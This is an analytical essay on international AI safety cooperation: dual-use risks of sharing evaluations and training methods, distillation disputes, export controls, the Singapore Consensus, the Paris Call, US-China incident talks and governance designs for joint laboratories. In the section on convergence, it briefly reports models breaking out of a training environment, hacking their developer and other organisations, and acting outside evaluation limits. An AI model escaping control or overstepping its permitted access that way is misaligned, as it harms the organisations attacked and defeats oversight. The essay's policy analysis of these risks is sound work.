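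The paper considers these risks in four areas of work. The first is verification, which means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The others are protocols (written procedures and best practices), infrastructure (which includes shared computers and research software), and evaluations.

| | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
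|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Unlikely if it only confirms known facts | Usually avoidable, for the same reason | Possible, since inspectors may see chip designs or a data centre's security | A hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance |
| **Protocols** | Unlikely, since they write down existing knowledge | Minimal if both sides already have that knowledge | Avoidable if they leave out sensitive subjects | No direct access to AI systems, but a country may bend a standard in its favour |
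| **Infrastructure** | Possible, since general tools also speed up other research | Possible, but both sides get the tools and can watch their use | Possible if it builds on national systems | High, since a partner could misuse computers or plant a backdoor |
| **Evaluations** | Mostly indirect, when developers compete for a high score | Possible, if testers share ways to get more out of a model | Depends on the subject: likely for hacking, unlikely for bias | Low for shared questions, higher if partners can reach each other's models |

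Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against either of those. Partners can write a protocol using only what both already know, and before verifying a claim they can agree on exactly what each will see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over and photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Shared computing clusters and evaluations are harder to restrict, because researchers can use a cluster for almost anything and a good evaluation depends on drawing out everything a model can do.

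Cooperating on verification looks harder, since it can expose secrets and a partner could sabotage it. A backdoor in a verification system could also do more harm than one in ordinary research software. If two countries agree to limit the size of their training runs and one can fake its figures, the other may be the only one keeping to the limit. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying people to find flaws.

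Encryption standards show that this can work, but also that written standards aren't as safe from sabotage as the table implies. In the 2000s, standards bodies approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. NIST, the US standards agency, withdrew it in 2014, after the press reported, based on leaked documents, that the National Security Agency had planted a backdoor. NIST had chosen its main encryption standard through an open competition. It selected a design by two Belgians in 2000, after cryptographers around the world had spent years trying to break the entries.

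The table can show where partners are least likely to do harm, but not where they would do the most good, because Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation.

### Methods that improve both safety and capability

Training a model to behave well falls outside the four areas, although it probably does more than any of them to shape how the model treats users. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then adjust the first model so that its answers get high scores from the second.

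Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give the answers that human raters prefer. The model can learn to politely refuse a request for a bomb recipe, but it also becomes more useful if raters prefer clear explanations and working code. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A lab that had shared the method early to make a rival's model safer would also have given the rival a much better product. RAND adds that developers can use the method to instil any values, including those of the Chinese Communist Party.

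The basic method of reinforcement learning from human feedback has been public for years, so explaining it to a rival now gives away little. The details still matter, such as which comparisons raters find hard and which reward settings cause trouble. Dual-use risk depends on when a technique is shared as well as what it is, because a technique that is sensitive this year may be in textbooks three years later.

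Tests of dangerous skills are a harder case because developers can also use them to train those skills. Suppose two countries write 100 hacking tasks, along with software that checks whether the model broke into each target. Evaluators use the software to score the model, but a developer can use the same check as a reward in training, much as the makers of K2 Think rewarded correct answers to maths problems. The model then gets better at hacking, and the developer can use the test to measure how fast it improves.

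If testers teach a partner how to draw out a model's full abilities, the partner can use the same techniques outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a way to get better answers and is now part of the standing instructions for some models.

The answer key to a test of biological skills may itself be dangerous. To judge whether a model could help someone make a virus more harmful, a grader needs to know which steps are correct. A partner who receives the questions and answers learns what the other country's experts consider important. Similarly, a joint estimate of how badly AI hackers could damage a power grid may require one side to describe the grid's weak points.

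Partners could avoid some of this by working together on harmless tests, such as whether a model states falsehoods, and running the sensitive ones separately. Researchers have also built early versions of secure testing environments that keep the questions private. These could let each government learn the other model's score without handing over its answer key. But it would have to trust the score without seeing the answers it was based on, and separate graders can disagree even about harmless questions.

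Research on how models work internally can also transfer capability. Its main purpose is to let developers check that a model is safe, but RAND reports that in a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would be especially useful to Chinese developers, who have less access to advanced chips.

### Whether to avoid technical subjects

Because of examples like these, RAND advises favouring protocols and incident reporting over technical work with China. It also suggests discussing how to run a safety institute and where to set "red lines", the levels of dangerous ability that should cause more concern.

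Sharing safety technology may create risks beyond leaking secrets. RAND compares it to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. When American officials withheld nuclear locks from Pakistan, they similarly worried that better control over its weapons might lead Pakistan to keep them closer to launch. An army might likewise put a more dependable AI system in charge of something it would never have entrusted to the old one. If accidents become half as likely per use but the army uses the system three times as often, the expected number of accidents rises by half.

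One objection is that China has many skilled researchers who will discover most of the same techniques anyway. RAND partly agrees but replies that even a few months' lead could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up. The argument is therefore strongest for new techniques and weak for those that Chinese researchers have already published.

A more serious objection is that low-risk subjects may be low-risk because they offer little to learn. Two countries can write down what both already know without either becoming safer. If Lim's committee had only agreed with China on a standard form for reporting launch failures, it would have given away no diagnostic skill, but China might have taken longer to find the fault and lost another rocket.

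Incident reporting partly answers this objection. All three Chinese AI regulations that RAND considered in January 2025 require some form of it, so the US could learn from China's experience as well as give help. A common definition of an AI incident would also let each country recognise problems that the other has already seen. RAND also values talks on incident reporting as a way to build trust for harder work later.

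RAND's advice makes sense as a starting point for governments with little trust in each other. It is less suitable for partners who are already building a model together, because they can't make it safe without discussing its training and its failures. They would do better to judge each technique by how much it would add to what the partner already knows and how far an accident could spread without it.

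### What American rules allow

American rules on research with China mostly depend on who the partner is, what is transferred and who pays. Bucknall and colleagues describe researchers checking collaborators against sanctions lists and consulting the Commerce Control List, which identifies items that need special care. A separate committee reviews foreign investment in the US. Bucknall and colleagues note that few of these checks cover the technical details of the work, so a researcher can approve a partner without asking whether a safety method would also make the partner's model more capable.

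US export rules have long exempted published research, so American and Chinese academics can generally write and publish a paper on AI safety together. The rules also apply inside the US, where showing controlled technology to a Chinese engineer counts as exporting it to China. Official cooperation is narrower. When the two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded sensitive new technologies such as AI.

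Building a frontier model together would be much harder. Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 restrict American investment in Chinese AI, including joint ventures. The rules require investors to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²³ calculations and prohibit investment in those above 10²⁵. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 22 trillion tokens would need about 4 × 10²⁴. An American company could build that model with a Chinese partner if it notified the Treasury, but the two couldn't build one three times as large with the same data. A joint study that involves no investment or joint venture falls outside these rules.

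Military technology comes under stricter rules. The Loral manager responsible for controlling technology transfers wrongly told the committee that it could freely discuss public information. An engineer can perform a "defence service" for a foreign country using only public facts, because an expert's choice of which facts to mention may itself help. This applies only to a list of military items, which doesn't include ordinary chatbots. But an American adviser who helped a Chinese laboratory make a military AI system more reliable could break the law even if the adviser shared only public information.

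### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said companies could still export most AI technology freely, and listed preventing misuse among its aims.

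The draft would let a foreign partner keep using a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. The partner could also build on technology that is already public, so projects like the Qwen-based version of SEA-LION could continue. But a Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a partner's computers abroad. The draft promises a simpler licensing procedure for new open-source releases.

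Foreign testers could send questions to a restricted model over the internet, but they would need a licensed copy to examine its internals on their own machines. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. A joint project that started now would therefore have to decide early which tests require a copy of the model.

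### The dispute over distillation

A model's answers can also transfer capability when another developer uses them to train its own model, a practice called distillation. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

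Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

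Partners in a joint project could allow distillation by contract, or use an open-weight model whose licence permits it, as MBZUAI did with GPT-OSS. They might do so for safety reasons, since training on 50,000 careful refusals from one partner's model could teach the other partner's model to refuse the same requests. But if the training data also includes the first model's helpful answers to difficult questions, the second model may learn to solve those problems as well.

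The dispute could also interfere with shared testing. A safety evaluator may send a model tens of thousands of questions, some of them deliberately difficult, and save every answer. To a company that sees only the incoming requests, this can look much like distillation. Blocking the accounts would protect the company's model but stop the test. Partners could avoid this by registering the testers' accounts beforehand and agreeing that nobody will train on the saved answers. The company would still have to take the agreement about training largely on trust, because it can't see what happens to the answers once they leave its servers.

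## Convergence without building together

A developer that adopts a foreign partner's safety practice might have adopted it anyway. In the earlier scoring example, the less strict partner rose from 4 to 7 while comparable outsiders rose from 4 to 6, so the project seemed to add one point. But suppose the outsiders would have reached only 5 on their own and gained the last point by copying a testing guide the project published. Then the project added two points to the partner's score and one to each outsider's. To judge what joint work contributes, one has to know how practices spread between countries that don't build models together.

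### Four explanations

Political scientists usually give four reasons why one government adopts another's policy, and the same reasons can apply to companies.

| Explanation | Why a developer adopts a practice | What to expect without a joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | A government or customer it depends on demands it | The practice lasts as long as the dependence |
| Competition | It wins customers, or rivals already do it | Standards follow those of rivals, up or down |
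| Learning | Evidence shows that it prevents harm | Adoption follows accidents or test results, and developers adapt the practice |
| Imitation | Respected developers do it | Documents look alike, but conduct lags behind |

In 2008, Charles Shipan and Craig Volden tested these four explanations on smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities and found evidence for all of them. Imitation had the shortest-lived effect, and large cities were less susceptible than small ones to pressure, competition and imitation. If countries behave like cities, which is a big assumption, the US and China should be hard to influence except through learning.

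Two countries may also change their safety practices for the same reason without influencing each other. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of a training environment and hacked both the company and Hugging Face. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), Google's Gemini and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also acted outside the intended limits of safety evaluations. If American and Chinese developers both secure their test environments better next year, each may be reacting to incidents involving its own models.

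### Selling into the strictest market

Trade can spread strict rules even if no government asks another to adopt them. David Vogel, an American political scientist, called this the "California effect", after the state's limits on car exhaust. Manufacturers that wanted Californian customers had to build cleaner cars. Once they had paid for the engineering, they had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, later described a "Brussels effect" for EU rules. This effect depends partly on whether making two versions of a product costs more than following the stricter rule everywhere.

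Suppose an AI developer has sales of €1 billion, a fifth of them in Europe. Europe requires a pre-release test that costs €2 million per model. The developer runs the test once for each model, so customers everywhere get a tested model. Europe also requires a filter that reduces sales by 1% wherever it is used. Using the filter worldwide would cost €10 million. Using it only in Europe would cost €2 million, plus perhaps €1 million to maintain a separate version, so the developer filters only European traffic. Market access rules should therefore spread tests and changes to training more easily than they spread filters on a server.

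A developer can also stay out of a market with strict rules. In December 2024 the Chinese company Tencent released HunyuanVideo, an open-weight video generator, under a licence that doesn't apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Three months earlier, Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 vision models had withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU. Neither company had to change its model to suit European regulators.

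Developers of the riskiest models who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to writing a safety framework much like those that American companies had already written voluntarily. Signing is optional, unlike complying with the AI Act itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The first list of signatories, which the European Commission published that August, included no Chinese company.

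Competition can also pull standards down. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Governments reason similarly. In September 2026, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

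But developers don't always have to match the least careful competitor. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that his company had slowed development before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that this undercuts the industry's usual argument that it can't escape the race.

### What Chinese developers copied and left out

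Western companies published their safety frameworks first. Anthropic's appeared in September 2023 and OpenAI's that December. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

Two Chinese documents followed. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments that a Chinese industry alliance had drawn up. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy.

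| Item | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments | Shanghai framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for serious risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People responsible for safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Openness | Publish a framework and report on it | Make models more transparent | Report risks and safeguards |
| Limit on acceptable risk | Each company sets its own | None | "Red lines", with "yellow lines" as early warnings |
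| Promise to stop | Don't develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below the limit | None | Suspend development or deployment beyond a red line |

The Chinese industry commitments kept the testing and the safety teams but left out the two items that could block a launch. The Shanghai framework restored both. Its yellow lines resemble the early-warning tests in the framework that Google DeepMind published in May 2024, so they are largely an adaptation.

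In a report published the same month, the Shanghai researchers applied the framework to models from several developers, testing them in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and self-replication. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most belonged there for biology and chemistry too. Under the framework, a model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, but the laboratory had no power over when other companies released their models.

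There is less evidence of changed conduct at the companies that do make those decisions. Under the Seoul commitments, Zhipu was due to publish a framework by February 2025, but it had not done so by the end of that year. The French developer Mistral also missed the deadline. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published a detailed safety evaluation eight months later, alongside a paper on the model in *Nature*. The company may have run some of the tests before the release, but outsiders could see the results only after developers had been downloading the model for months.

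Pressure doesn't explain well why the documents resemble each other, because no Western government could require these texts. Market access is also a weak explanation as long as Chinese companies can reach foreign users by publishing model weights. The industry commitments look more like imitation, since the companies took up the general activities without the demanding conditions. The Shanghai researchers adapted the method and used it, which looks more like learning. Both the commitments and the method reached China without a jointly built model.

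### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists from the rival blocs also write documents together. In May 2026 Singapore hosted the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which led to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it in July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Ya-Qin Zhang, who once ran Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, sat on the steering committee, as did the heads of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The listed affiliations include the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes but not the American one. They also don't include DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, two of China's best-known makers of open-weight models.

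The 2025 edition divided safety research into assessing risk, building safer systems and controlling systems after deployment. The new edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because rising misuse and malfunctions have shown that prevention alone isn't enough. It also gives more attention to open-weight models, which it estimates are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. It recommends that testers retrain these models to be harmful before release, to see how dangerous they could become. It describes careful filtering of the training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

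A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, including giving an agent no more access than it needs, keeping records that people can audit, and making sure someone can interrupt it. For each, the report describes the rules in places such as the US, China, Singapore and the EU, along with technical practices from industry. An engineer in Hangzhou or San Francisco could use it to find a safeguard that a foreign competitor already has.

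Bengio and colleagues state that the consensus is scientific, "not a policy document". It sets no threshold for how dangerous a retrained model may be before its developer has to withhold the weights. A company can send a researcher to help write the recommendation about malicious retraining and still publish its next model without running the recommended test. The document says existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. For child sexual abuse material, it describes the science as fairly mature and standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles. More agreement among scientists wouldn't remove those obstacles by itself.

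The contributors argue that sharing much safety research benefits every party and gives up little or no competitive advantage. This is most plausible for problems such as filtering abuse images, and less obvious for testing models' hacking skills, since the tests can help a developer improve those skills.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 goes further than research priorities, because governments and companies signed it as institutions. The first government signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri signed for civil society.

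Besides the common evaluation framework and reporting format, the signatories agreed to create a public repository of testing material, which could include benchmarks, stress-test results and protocols for attacking a model to find flaws. The declaration, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, names the international network of former AI safety institutes as a body that could make results easier to compare. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reports that companies also promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong.

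The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that the competent national authorities set or recognise. A company in a country with few binding standards can therefore sign without taking on many new duties.

Nichols notes that Google and Meta did not sign either, and that it isn't yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. The first real test would be whether a company shuts down a profitable system under the declaration or lets an outside tester publish an embarrassing result. It is too early to expect much of either, less than a month after the signing.

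Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Paris Call for LawZero, and the representatives of SaferAI and AI Safety Connect also contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Similar wording in the two documents would therefore be weak evidence that separate groups reached the same conclusion. This overlap could still help a practice spread, because Chinese companies absent from Paris can hear much the same advice from these people in Singapore.

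### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also building its own coalition. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that China presented the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI, so that a few American companies would not dominate the technology.

Pakistan is a founding member. At the UN Security Council in September, its foreign minister supported human control over AI but warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg thinks this refers to American export controls on chips, or to rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. Developing countries have made similar complaints about nuclear export controls since the 1970s. Pakistan has experienced such denial itself, as the US paid for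 simpler security aid but withheld its advanced weapon locks.

The complaint has some force. Extensive pre-release testing may catch a dangerous model, but rich companies can afford it most easily. Safeguards can also hinder legitimate users. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Council that when his team tried to use closed American models to defend itself against the July attack, the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open Chinese model instead.

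Not every safety rule is a disguised trade barrier. A rule is easier to defend if it applies equally to the country that proposes it and if developers elsewhere can get the tests and help they need to comply. Otherwise, countries may see the rule as part of the other bloc's trade policy and reject both.

The new organisation could spread safety practices among its members through training, shared tests or imitation of Chinese rules. Practices might then converge within each bloc while the gap between the blocs widens. If ten countries settle on a standard of 8 and 29 others settle on 4, each group can truthfully say it has harmonised, even though the two standards differ.

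### The US-China talks

In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it then, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called their exchange the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' existing trade consultations. Other officials from the two governments had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, without creating a lasting channel. The New York meeting came at an unpromising time, because 12 days earlier the US had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. China rejected the accusation as "groundless".

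At the New York meeting, the US proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the system could become the first US-China mechanism for managing an AI crisis. Sun argues that the two sides don't need to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. Named contacts and agreed categories of incident would help each side find out what had happened before assuming it was an attack.

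Suppose an autonomous agent running on Chinese servers breaks into an American power company. The US would want to know whether the cause was a fault, a criminal or the Chinese state. A quick message from China might prevent retaliation for an accident, but it might also be a lie, so the US would still need its own evidence.

The two presidents took different positions in public. On 24 September Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and called for keeping AI under human control. But by 26 September, their governments had announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue separate from the trade talks.

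The two official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same. The American one refers to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and schedules the next exchange "by November". The Chinese one refers to AI and says "in November". Neither passage defines an incident. Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese opinion article, describes the change as formally upgrading the talks to a bilateral mechanism. It suggests the two countries work towards recognising each other's standards for safety testing, watermarks and labels on AI-generated content.

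Mutual recognition would save companies from testing a product twice. It could also lower standards, because a developer could choose whichever country had the easier test. Each regulator would need good evidence about how the other works, and the FAA spent years trying to get such evidence about Chinese aircraft certification.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover best practices for testing advanced models before their release. This is the part of the talks that comes closest to spreading a safety practice. A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

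Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for safety cooperation. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the US had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that week.

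The military pledge appears broader than one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But by 28 November neither side had explained how the new pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It isn't publicly clear whether the separate AI dialogue met in November as planned. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

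So far, the governments have changed what they discuss and promised to change how they communicate. Neither has publicly attributed a new testing rule, a delayed release or a cancelled military system to the talks. A good test of the incident channel would be whether a government reported an embarrassing accident that the other side had not yet discovered. Past experience is discouraging, since American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

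Companies may also fail to notice or report incidents. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposal lacked private-sector involvement. Suppose AI companies have 100 serious incidents in a year and notice 80 of them. If they report 40 to their own government, and it passes on half of those, the other country hears about 20. Staffing the channel day and night wouldn't help with the 60 that never reached either government.

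### What a joint build could add

These practices and promises all spread without a joint model, so a joint project shouldn't get credit just because its partners publish similar frameworks or agree to test for similar dangers. Such a project could add three things that are hard to get through documents and meetings.

One thing that joint development adds is daily contact. The Shanghai researchers could adapt Western frameworks without it, but only colleagues see how a safety team handles a borderline result the day before a launch. They also see which rules the team quietly ignores, so they may pick up bad habits as well as good ones.

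Partners also share some of the consequences of a failure. If a Chinese company's own model causes an accident, an American competitor may gain customers. If the two companies built the model together, both could lose money and reputation, so each has a reason to care how carefully the other works. That incentive is weaker when one partner gets most of the profit and the other gets most of the blame. Sharing the consequences also doesn't settle who makes the decisions, as the leak on the International Space Station showed.

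The third is access to each other's systems. A government that receives an alert learns that something went wrong with a foreign model. A partner with the training records and weights can reproduce the failure, look for its cause and check whether the fix works. But this access might cover only the joint model. Each partner could keep its most capable models to itself, and the other would still depend on published frameworks and official alerts to learn how safely those models were run.

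## Designs for a multinational frontier model project

Partners would have the most contact and access in a laboratory that several countries own and run together. Researchers have drawn up several plans for one, most of which go into detail about chips and money. A plan's effect on safety practices would depend more on who belongs, who votes, who can stop a training run or a release, who holds the weights, and what happens when a member leaves.

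### How a voting rule sets the standard

Suppose five countries share a laboratory, and each would require a different amount of testing before releasing a model. On the ten-point scale used earlier, their standards are 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. Each country votes for a release only if the testing meets its own standard.

| Rule for releasing a model | Testing the model needs |
|---|---|
| All five must agree | 8 |
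| Three of the five must agree | 6 |
| Votes follow money, and the country that wants 4 pays 60% | 4 |
| Any member may release it | 4 |

If all five countries have to agree, the strictest one sets the standard for everyone. If a simple majority is enough, the group adopts the middle country's standard. If votes are weighted by funding, the largest funder can impose whatever standard it prefers, strict or lax.

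A unanimity rule can also keep a low standard in place. If the laboratory already tests at level 4 and needs all five votes to change its rules, the country content with level 4 can block every improvement. A cautious founder should therefore insist that the laboratory release no model until the members approve it.

Members could each hold a veto over training runs, enforced by the hardware. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes chips that would start a training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. Engineers would still have to develop these chips, and the signatures wouldn't stop anyone from copying a finished model.

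### A partnership without the US or China

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have AI talent, data and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on the Singapore Consensus. The paper argues that countries that rely on American or Chinese models risk losing access to them, while countries that avoid these models risk falling behind.

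The US controls an estimated 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. The argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries that share one training run pay for it only once.

| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
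| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

If costs kept growing at their past rates, 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters, a run would cost about $38 billion and a cluster about $74 billion in 2030. Abecassis and colleagues warn that these figures are rough and cite a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that runs would already cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

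They rely on Europe having five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 specialised chips. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the plan had grown to seven, at a cost of about €30 billion. That might be enough to start competing, but Belfield expects the largest training run of 2030 to need the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The estimate of available talent is also generous. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 work in or come from countries other than the US and China. That figure includes people who have moved to the US, so the partnership would have to persuade many of them to leave jobs there.

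Of the blueprint's arguments, the commercial one is the most relevant to safety. Abecassis and colleagues call reliable AI an unmet market need, because high-value industries want to be able to control and trust AI tools before using them widely. They think bridge powers could meet this need, helped by strong data protection and the rule of law. If they are right, careful testing would win customers, and competitors would have a reason to copy it.

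However, they don't support this with sales figures or a survey. Customers also want only some kinds of safety. A bank will pay for a model that calculates correctly and keeps its data private. It has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a virus, since other people would suffer most of the harm.

The partnership would commit itself to responsible development, partly to attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of private laboratories. But the blueprint doesn't include a voting rule, a danger threshold, a power to stop a training run or terms for leaving. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. A short memo meant to interest governments can reasonably leave these choices open, but they would determine whose safety standard the laboratory followed.

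Some of its recommendations could also make caution harder. Abecassis and colleagues want appointed managers to have operational autonomy so that the partnership can avoid long searches for consensus, but those searches also give a strict member a chance to object. They add that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else. They see this as an advantage, but it would also be hard for members to agree to withhold a dangerous model.

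In Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025), Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle propose a similar plan for an international public-private laboratory, for places such as Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The published summary emphasises democratic values and open infrastructure but doesn't specify voting rules, a power to stop a training run or terms for leaving. If openness included publishing the model weights, a member that left would lose little.

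### A partnership led by the US

Belfield proposes that the US government build frontier models with its allies and Western AI companies. The allies would include the UK, some EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Belfield considers the F-35 fighter the closest precedent, with allies paying different amounts and receiving different levels of access.

Belfield considers giving every country a veto, giving every country one vote, or weighting votes by funding. All three could cause gridlock or leave the US outvoted, so Belfield expects that the US would make the decisions and notify or consult the others. The allies' main power would be the threat to leave, which carries some weight because the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. But Belfield points out that the East Asian allies depend on the US for their defence,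 which makes it harder for them to leave over a testing rule.

The computing clusters would be in the US, so an ally that left might lose access to chips it had helped to buy. The lead country can also expel a member, as the US did in 2019 when it removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system. Turkey said it had already paid about $1.4 billion, but no F-35s reached Turkey.

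The partnership could keep the weights in one place and let members use the model over the internet, or it could send secure copies to a licensed organisation in each country. With the second option, inspectors would have to make sure that nobody passed a copy on or trained it for a dangerous purpose. The licensed organisations could also accidentally weaken the model's refusals, as anyone who builds a derived model can.

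Belfield thinks this partnership would be safer than a private or purely American project. The US would have to produce evidence that persuaded its partners, and a comfortable lead over rivals would leave time for testing. The first benefit depends on how much the US wants to keep its partners, since it could legally ignore their advice.

The project might spread safety rules most effectively before it started, through its conditions for membership. Belfield suggests that members might first have to join an agreement under which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. A government that wanted to join the project would have to adopt the rules at home and keep them for as long as it needed chips.

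Security measures inside the laboratory could limit what members learned from each other. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who passed secrets from the American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. To keep out spies like Fuchs, the project might restrict foreign travel, exclude people with close family in hostile countries and ban personal devices. Engineers would then find it harder to work side by side and pass on tacit knowledge.

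### One laboratory for rivals

Belfield rejects a joint US-Chinese project as neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has too many military uses and the risk of theft is too high. Others have proposed a laboratory that rivals would share, including Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, who suggested a Multinational AGI Consortium in 2023. It would be the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a ban on everyone else. The three did not address whether governments would accept this.

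A veto would be much stronger if a working ban kept countries from training frontier models outside the project, since a member that lost a vote couldn't take its engineers and train the model at home. Without such a ban, a rival could learn from the joint laboratory while secretly continuing its own work. The US and the Soviet Union faced a similar difficulty in 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union objected that the US would keep its bombs until the controls were in place, and that no country could veto punishments for violations.

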